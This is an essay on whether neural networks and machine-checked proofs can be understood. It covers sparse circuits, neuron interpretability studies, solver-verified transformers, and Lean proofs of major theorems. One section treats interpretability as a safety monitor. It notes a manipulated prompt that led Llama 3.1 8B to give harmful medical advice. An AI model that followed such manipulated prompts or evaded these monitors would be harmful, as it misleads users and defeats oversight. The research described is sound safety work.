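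Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues consider them unlikely ever to match the best models, and have trouble keeping circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. They interpreted three circuits in detail, which they had picked because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

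Gao and colleagues use two tests to show that their circuits are faithful, meaning that the model really uses them. A circuit still works when the rest of the model is fixed at average values, and the model does badly when only the circuit is removed. They write that fixing units at their averages is "not a perfect measure of faithfulness" and that full confidence would take a stricter test. One candidate is causal scrubbing, which swaps in values from other inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is right, and checks that the behaviour stays the same.

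They also tried to carry the results over to dense models. Two learned translations, called bridges, convert a dense model's values into a sparse model's and back, much like a bridging hypothesis fitted by computer. When they changed the sparse model's "quote type" value from double to single and translated the change back, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar experiment with colons at the ends of lines had a weaker effect.

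Limiting the number of active neurons also makes them easier to interpret. In one test, a language model describes a neuron from the texts that activate it, then uses the description to guess which new texts will activate it. The guesses were right 86.6 per cent of the time for the story model built by Korznikov and colleagues, compared with 60.5 per cent for a dense model with the same prediction error and 50 per cent by chance. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons alone gave the word "eat" 95 per cent of its usual probability. Removing those 11 still left about 20 per cent. Other neurons can therefore do part of the same job, so a small group that is enough to produce an answer may not be the whole reason for it.

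### Neurons that may have been readable all along

Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that much of this separating was unnecessary. He had helped to find the circuit that introduced superposition, in which a car detector in an image model seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. He now thinks he and his colleagues misread it, since no later neuron recombined the pieces into a car detector. He retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, with ordinary improvements to its architecture. He had found almost no readable neurons in the last layer of the original, but in the retrained version 99 to 100 per cent were easy to interpret.

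For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. Roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He thinks an apparently arbitrary mixture is often a concept that grew during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He warns that the percentages depend on the weakest activation included and on what counts as a single thing.

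Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts. Silencing the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron by experimenting on it. Using that description, a second model could distinguish passages in which the neuron fires from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. The second model's token-by-token predictions of the neuron's strong activations undid 73 per cent of the repairable damage from silencing the neuron.

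The first test is fairly easy, because a passage that activates a neuron for Colorado looks very different from random text. The second test is closer to what a checker needs, and more than a quarter of the repairable effect is missing in that test. Tigges and colleagues also find that some neurons really do have several unrelated uses.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion by examining what neurons contribute to the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the model towards the word "John" whether the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. This counts as one concept because the neuron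 adds the same name in both settings. The 1 per cent figure is therefore compatible with many neurons firing for several unrelated reasons.

Shone and Dunlap read the neurons' outputs with the J-lens, a technique that finds the words an internal value makes a model ready to say. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, where they find that the concepts a model can report sit on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. Because the J-lens translates values into words, it is likely to be least informative about values that no words describe. It is also somewhat noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that the original version averages over many positions in a text, some of which corrupt the result, and they offer a version that filters out most of those positions.

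### How many neurons, and on which texts

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the silencing experiment on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each model, the analysis measured how many neurons had to stay on for each token to keep the rise in prediction error within the same 2.9 per cent. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number of them.

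| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Reading the names of the 286,000 neurons active for a single token would take more than three days at one name per second. That list is far shorter than a full trace, which has billions of operations, but it is still not a short list of reasons. The analysis also suggests that expert neurons look selective partly because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, a simple automatic grouping of the same tokens made the neurons look almost as selective. This check has not yet been run on the model that Tigges and colleagues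 used, and Cammarata's 90 per cent has not yet been tested.

Another reply, from testingthewaters (2026) in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, is that explanations should be tested on nonsense, on patterns the model must learn from the prompt, and on prompts meant to trick a model into misbehaving. An explanation should also predict a model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. This is a fair demand, because people most want reasons for unusual cases, where a description based on ordinary text may fail. The bracket circuit is a small example of an explanation that passed such a test.

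These results make it hard to claim that the values inside language models generally mean nothing to people. Measurements in 2023 seemed to support that claim, but better tools and newer models have removed most of the support. The evidence for human meaning is strongest for large activations on ordinary text. No study has shown that names for neurons are precise enough to replace their activation values.

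### From a named value to a step that makes sense

Naming every value would still not make every step understandable. Suppose researchers find three features in the chess network, all with clear names, and the network adds them up as follows:

- White's king is exposed: value 2, weight −0.3
- White has an extra pawn: value 1, weight +0.8
- Black's bishop is shut in: value 1, weight +0.6

The total is −0.6 + 0.8 + 0.6 = +0.8. A chess player understands each name, can confirm the sum, and would agree that each feature pushes the total in the right direction. But the verdict depends on the weights. If the exposed king's weight were −0.8 instead of −0.3, the total would be −0.2 and Black would stand slightly better. The list doesn't show why −0.3 is right. The number came from training, and a player can judge it only from experience with many similar positions.

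Readers can understand the step from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin" because they already know the fact that justifies it. They can understand the quotation-mark circuit because its rule is simple enough that anyone can see why copying the type of the opening mark gives the right closing mark. In both cases, readers know what the values stand for and why these inputs should produce that output. Research on single neurons mostly measures whether people can tell what the values stand for.

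A neuron's name may also describe only what activates the neuron or only what it promotes. The automatic description of the texts that activate the "John" neuron doesn't mention "John". Arora and colleagues' system, ADAG, therefore describes both. It finds the neurons that matter for an answer and groups those with similar roles. One language model then describes which prompt words drive each group and which output words the group promotes. Another tries to predict the actual numbers from the descriptions alone.

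On the questions about state capitals, the automatic descriptions were compared with labels people wrote for the same groups. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction.

| Average correlation over eight groups | Human labels | Automatic descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Which prompt words drive the group | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| Which output words the group promotes | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The automatic descriptions are therefore about as good as people's on one side and better on the other, at least for a circuit that researchers already understood well. A correlation of 0.8 still leaves about 36 per cent of the variation unexplained. The descriptions link each group to input and output words. A reader learns that a group responds to "Dallas" and promotes "Austin", but has to work out the reasoning in between from the order of the groups.

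Part of the difficulty may lie in how information passes between neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects neurons to be largely free of superposition, because interference between overlapping concepts would cause too much noise. She does expect superposition in the residual stream, where the need to save space is much greater. If so, every neuron could have a clear name even though its input mixed many concepts, and a reader would have to separate those concepts to see why the neuron fired.

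### Partial readings as warnings

For some purposes an incomplete account is good enough. A company that wants to know whether a model is about to help with an attack needs a reliable warning, even if large parts of the computation remain unexplained. ADAG, for example, identified groups of neurons responsible for harmful medical advice that Llama 3.1 8B gave in response to a manipulated prompt, and changing these groups changed the model's behaviour. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons picked by their descriptions detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

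Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that over the past year the team has turned to work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring and investigating the causes of bad behaviour. One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing their reasoning down, so reading their text reveals less. One of the largest groups in the field is therefore no longer mainly trying to produce a full account of how models work, though this is little evidence about whether such an account is possible.

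### A circuit that a solver can check

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, tries to restore exactness by pairing a circuit with a readable rule and a solver-checked proof that the circuit follows the rule. A solver is a program that searches for values satisfying a list of constraints. Here it searches for an input on which the circuit and the rule disagree, and either finds one or proves that none exists.

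The largest example again chooses between single and double quotation marks, in a transformer about the size of the smallest GPT-2. Somani first trained a version with parts that are easier to describe to a solver and removed its rescaling steps, which hardly affected its predictions. He then replaced an attention head with a short program that selects words by their identity and position. The resulting circuit has three connections, running from the input word through one MLP and the program to the output. The solver confirmed four properties over a fixed set of 1,280 prompts:

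- The circuit makes the same choice as the written rule on every prompt.
- Changes to the prompt that should not matter leave the choice the same.
- Each connection is needed, since removing it changes the choice on 640 prompts.
- No change of up to 0.01 in each number of the final residual stream can alter the choice.

Running all 1,280 prompts would establish the first property. The last property covers infinitely many possible changes, so running the model cannot test them all. The complete check took 67 seconds.

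Installing a readable program in a model does not guarantee that the model uses it. In a smaller model with about 8,000 parameters, further training restored the right behaviour but routed the computation around the program. A reader would have had a clear and correct rule that the model did not need to produce its answer. For the larger model, Somani therefore froze everything except the program's connections to the rest of the model, so that training could not create a new way around it.

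The solver therefore verified a modified model, and only its choice between two symbols. Circuits found in the model without such rebuilding were often nearly exact but failed on prompts outside the data used to find them. For a version of the task with square and curly brackets, the extracted circuit was exact only when it kept all 144 attention heads. Somani concludes that at this scale "we must build the object we can verify". The solver also found a prompt outside the 1,280 on which even the rebuilt circuit is wrong, and Somani keeps that prompt on record.

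## What machine-checked proofs show about checking and understanding

People can believe a solver's proof that a circuit obeys a rule without following the solver's search. Mathematicians have had proofs of this kind since 1976. They show what checking every step achieves when no person can take in the whole proof.

### The four-colour theorem

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map on which countries with a common border must differ in colour. (Haken's son Armin later proved that the pigeonhole principle has no short resolution proofs.)

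In their proof, Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need five colours and considered one with as few countries as possible. This map cannot contain a country with only three neighbours. If it did, one could remove that country, colour the smaller map with four colours, then put the country back and give it a colour that none of its neighbours has. Appel and Haken listed more than 1,400 patterns of countries that a computer could rule out by related arguments. Checking a single pattern could require going through nearly 200,000 colourings of the countries around it. They also showed, mostly by hand, that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of these patterns, so no such map exists.

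In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians who accepted the four-color proof had changed their idea of what a proof is. Until then proofs had been surveyable, meaning that a person could read and check them from start to finish. Nobody had read the computer's part of this one, which took more than 1,000 hours of machine time. In Tymoczko's view, mathematicians believed that part because they had evidence that the machine worked, much as physicists trust an instrument. He compared this to an imagined community of mathematicians on Mars who accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof because Simon, a genius, has been right so often.

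Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need surveyability to verify a proof, but that it is not part of what makes something a proof. On this view, a computer extends people's ability to check proofs, as better notation does. Others pointed out that a long hand calculation also depends on memory and on written marks not changing.

The reply has held up well on certainty. In 2005 Georges Gonthier finished a version of the proof for Coq, a proof assistant. People write definitions, theorems and proofs in such a program in a formal language, and a small core, the kernel, checks every step against fixed rules. Instead of trusting programs written for this one theorem, readers of Gonthier's proof have to trust a kernel that has checked many other proofs. But the formal proof still works through 633 patterns, and nobody can explain why four colours are enough without a long list of cases. Tymoczko's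 complaint describes this lack of explanation well, even if he was wrong to see it as a weakness in the evidence.

### Two hundred terabytes about the number 7,825

Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if the squares of the smaller two add up to the square of the largest, as with 3, 4 and 5. Suppose we want to colour every number from 1 to n red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed in 2016 that this is possible for n up to 7,824 and impossible for n = 7,825.

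The possible half has a short proof, a list of 7,824 colours that a program can compare with every triple in an instant. Proving the other half requires excluding all 2^7,825 colourings, a number with 2,356 digits. Heule and his colleagues split the problem into about a million cases and ran a solver on each, which took two days on 800 processor cores. The solver's record of its reasoning came to about 200 terabytes. Someone reading 25 characters per second without a break would need some 250,000 years to finish it.

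The starting clauses are statements such as "3, 4 and 5 are not all red", and most of the later ones follow by simple logic. Anyone could understand any single step, so only the proof's length keeps a reader from finishing it. A reader who did finish would know that every case fails, which they already knew from the theorem, but not why the limit is 7,825 rather than some other number.

### Why a checked proof settles more than a checked trace

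One rule of logic allows a proof to go from "A" and "A implies B" to "B". If both premises are true, so is the conclusion, whatever A and B are about. A checker can therefore ignore the subject. If a proof starts from true axioms and every step follows such a rule, the last line is also true. Much like the man in Searle's Chinese room, the checker processes symbols without understanding them, but this doesn't make the result any less certain.

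Each step in the chess network's trace is a true statement of arithmetic, so the full trace is in effect a formal proof too. But no line in it says which side has the better position, and the rules of arithmetic alone cannot yield such a claim from those lines. Checking the trace therefore establishes only the execution claim, unlike checking a theorem's proof, which establishes the correctness claim.

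Chess has examples of the second kind. Programs have worked backwards from checkmates to find the result of perfect play in every position with at most seven pieces, including kings. The resulting tables cover more than 400 trillion positions. One can check an entry such as "White mates in 12" locally, by looking at the entries for the positions one move later. In one position the stronger side can force mate but needs 549 moves, many of which make no sense even to strong players. They can still be certain of the verdict, because every entry is a claim about chess and every check preserves its truth.

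This option is available only when someone can state the claim formally. "White can force mate" has an exact definition, but "White stands better" has one only if it means that White wins with perfect play, which is probably not what a commentator means. Nobody has a list of axioms for proving a claim such as "this is sound medical advice". Some claims about a network's behaviour can be stated precisely, such as "this network finds the largest of four numbers on at least 95 per cent of inputs". Gross and colleagues proved statements like this one.

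### Seventeen million lines for the Riemann hypothesis

The largest example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, found with the company's model Claude and released on 20 November 2026. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, the hypothesis is that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. This gives the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value.

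Alpöge published the proof only as code for the proof assistant Lean, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. His attempts at a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called the result an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof within a day. They followed a list of four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published just over a week before (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Does the statement in Lean say what mathematicians mean by the theorem? Does the code compile? Is that statement the one it actually proves? And does the proof get through only because of a bug in the kernel?

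Computers can answer the last three. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools compared the proved theorem with Mathlib's statement, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that one of these checkers went through all 1,484,729 declarations (definitions and proved statements) that the main theorems depend on. The theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

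The proof has many lines, but people have read more. A model with 7 billion parameters performs roughly 800 times as many operations for a single token as the proof has lines. A hundred readers who each took in one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would finish the proof in about two months. They would then be sure that the hypothesis is true, which the proof checkers established in a day, but they would understand no better why it is true.

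### Someone still has to read the statement

Answering Buzzard's question about whether the formal statement matches the informal one requires a person who knows what both mean. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0 and Lean will accept a proof that 3 − 5 + 5 = 5. The kernel has made no mistake, but a reader who takes the minus sign in its ordinary sense will believe something false. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, worries less about bugs than about a proof assistant verifying a different theorem from the one people had in mind.

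For the Riemann hypothesis, the risk is small because the formal statement is in Mathlib, where experts in number theory and Lean had vetted it, and is very short compared with the proof. Formal proof reduces what a person has to understand from millions of lines to a statement and the definitions behind it.

Matching the Lean proof to the paper's claim took more care for the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time at least 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some setting of n variables satisfies a list of clauses with three literals each. OpenAI disproved the hypothesis in October 2026 with an algorithm found by its AI. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow gives the exponent in the algorithm's running time as proportional to n·log log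 n/√(log n), which eventually falls below any fixed multiple of n. He notes that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound than its paper.

Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, checked the Lean statement by hand and found that it correctly expresses the intended result for this weaker bound, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. He also worked out from the paper that the version with the best bound tries every setting of the variables on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The theorem is true and important, but "faster than exponential" here doesn't mean the algorithm is faster in practice.

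Anthropic published its own refutation on the same day. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) objects that AI models wrote the Lean proof and that other copies of those models compared it with the printed one. This doesn't weaken the formal theorem, since the kernel checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it, but it matters to anyone who relies on the printed text. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that verifying an AI's formal version of a proof does not guarantee that the proof in ordinary language is correct. People who read the ordinary-language proof may therefore understand a faulty paraphrase instead of the real argument.

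### How people made the proofs readable

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results, many with Lean proofs. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns systems of equations of the form x − y = b modulo a prime p. The conjecture is that for some large enough p, even if 99 per cent of the equations can hold together, finding values that satisfy just 1 per cent of them is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as 3-SAT up to polynomial factors.

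The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently no human had yet understood more than a few of the 372 proofs. He quoted messages from the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the conjecture since about 2009. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help. To find the two main properties of a central construction, she asked the model GPT-6 Astra, which assembled them from claims all over the paper. The proof introduced a new code (a way of representing data with built-in redundancy) that she called "some alien craziness".

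Moshkovitz then studied the proof with several colleagues, including Johan Håstad, whose switching lemma shows that parity needs large shallow circuits. By the end of the month she was lecturing on it. In the abstract for one lecture, which appears in Aaronson's *Podcast about the Topic* (2026), she offers her "mental map of the proof". She describes the innovation as "Hadamard with a noise test". The Hadamard code, which is well known to complexity theorists, encodes a string of bits by listing the parity of every subset of them. She also identified parts of the proof that may be useful elsewhere, such as a simple quadratic function that behaves like a linear one. Nobody could have got this understanding from the kernel's check, and her certainty that the theorem is true hardly depended on it.

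The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis followed a similar course, but faster. Russell Impagliazzo, who had proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, called the first version he received completely unreadable, as 许 (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*. The academics OpenAI had brought in rewrote it more clearly before the release, and they plan a fully human-readable proof. Two days after the announcement, Fortnow pointed readers to shorter proofs by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, which are simpler because they don't aim for the best bound. Fortnow had not verified the result but considered it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false.

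A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted a self-contained, 18-page proof. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes them as saying that the main ideas behind the constructions were their own and that they used ChatGPT to try out definitions, turn sketches into formal arguments and help with the writing. AI can also help by only rewriting an existing proof. Gasarch mentions that Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games proof and got one.

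Readers are much less far along with the Riemann hypothesis. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves outright. A reader can follow the argument down to those statements but has to rely on Lean for the rest. The guide is usable as a partial explanation, and mathematicians are used to citing theorems whose proofs they have never read, although usually somebody else has read them.

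Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, compares the complaint that AI proofs give no insight with a familiar problem in software. His doctoral thesis studied what programmers said aloud while they worked on existing code. A program can run correctly for years while its maintainers do not know what some part of it is for. Proofs in Lean are also programs of a kind, and a successful compile gives a maintainer about as much insight into a proof as into any other program.

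These cases are encouraging about translation, because people found short, readable versions of two of the proofs within weeks. The obscurity of the first versions was therefore poor evidence that no clear ones existed. But mathematicians already knew that the theorems were true, which gave them excellent reason to keep looking. Someone looking for reasons for a network's verdict on a chess position doesn't have that assurance, because the verdict may be wrong.

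### Lemmas, and what happens without them

Readable proofs depend heavily on lemmas, intermediate results that are proved once and then used by name. In formal logic, the cut rule allows this by joining a proof of a lemma to a proof that derives the theorem from it. Gerhard Gentzen showed in the 1930s that a mechanical procedure, cut elimination, can remove every use of this rule. Roughly, it replaces each appeal to a lemma with a copy of the lemma's proof, adapted to that case. In the resulting proof, every formula is built from parts of the assumptions and the conclusion, so no new concept appears.

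The philosopher George Boolos warned about how much longer flattening can make a proof in a 1984 paper called *Don't Eliminate Cut*. In his example, reworded here, the number 1 is lucky, and if x is lucky, so is x + 1. Addition can be regrouped, so y + (x + x) = (y + x) + x. The task is to prove that 1 doubled 128 times, which is 2^128, is lucky without using mathematical induction, which would prove that all the numbers are lucky at once.

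Without a lemma, one has to show that 2 is lucky, then 3, then 4, and so on for about 3.4 × 10^38 steps. A short proof introduces a new idea. Call x safe if x is lucky and adding x to any lucky number gives a lucky number. Then:

- 1 is safe, by the two assumptions about lucky numbers.
- If x is safe, x + x is lucky, because it is the lucky number x with x added to it.
- Adding x + x to a lucky number is the same as adding x twice, and the result is lucky each time. So x + x is safe too.

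Applying this lemma 128 times, starting from 1, shows that 2^128 is safe and therefore lucky. Boolos's fully formal proof has fewer than 3,300 symbols, while any cut-free proof has more than 10^38. Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov had shown in 1979 that the increase can be even larger in general, outgrowing 2^n, 2^(2^n) and every other tower of exponentials of fixed height.

Cut elimination removes the lemmas from a proof, which is roughly like flattening a circuit. Lemmas shorten proofs in the same way that the new variables in extended resolution shorten proofs of the pigeonhole principle. The only proof short enough to read uses the term "safe", which appears in neither the assumptions nor the conclusion, so requiring reasons in the original vocabulary would rule it out.

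But a name can shorten a proof without meaning anything to the reader. Each of the 1,484,729 declarations behind the Riemann proof has a name in Lean, and without names the proof would presumably be far too long for any computer. Most of these names don't help a number theorist understand the argument. "Safe" helps because its definition takes one sentence and readers can see at once why doubling preserves it. Moshkovitz's "Hadamard with a noise test" helps because her audience has known the Hadamard code for years.
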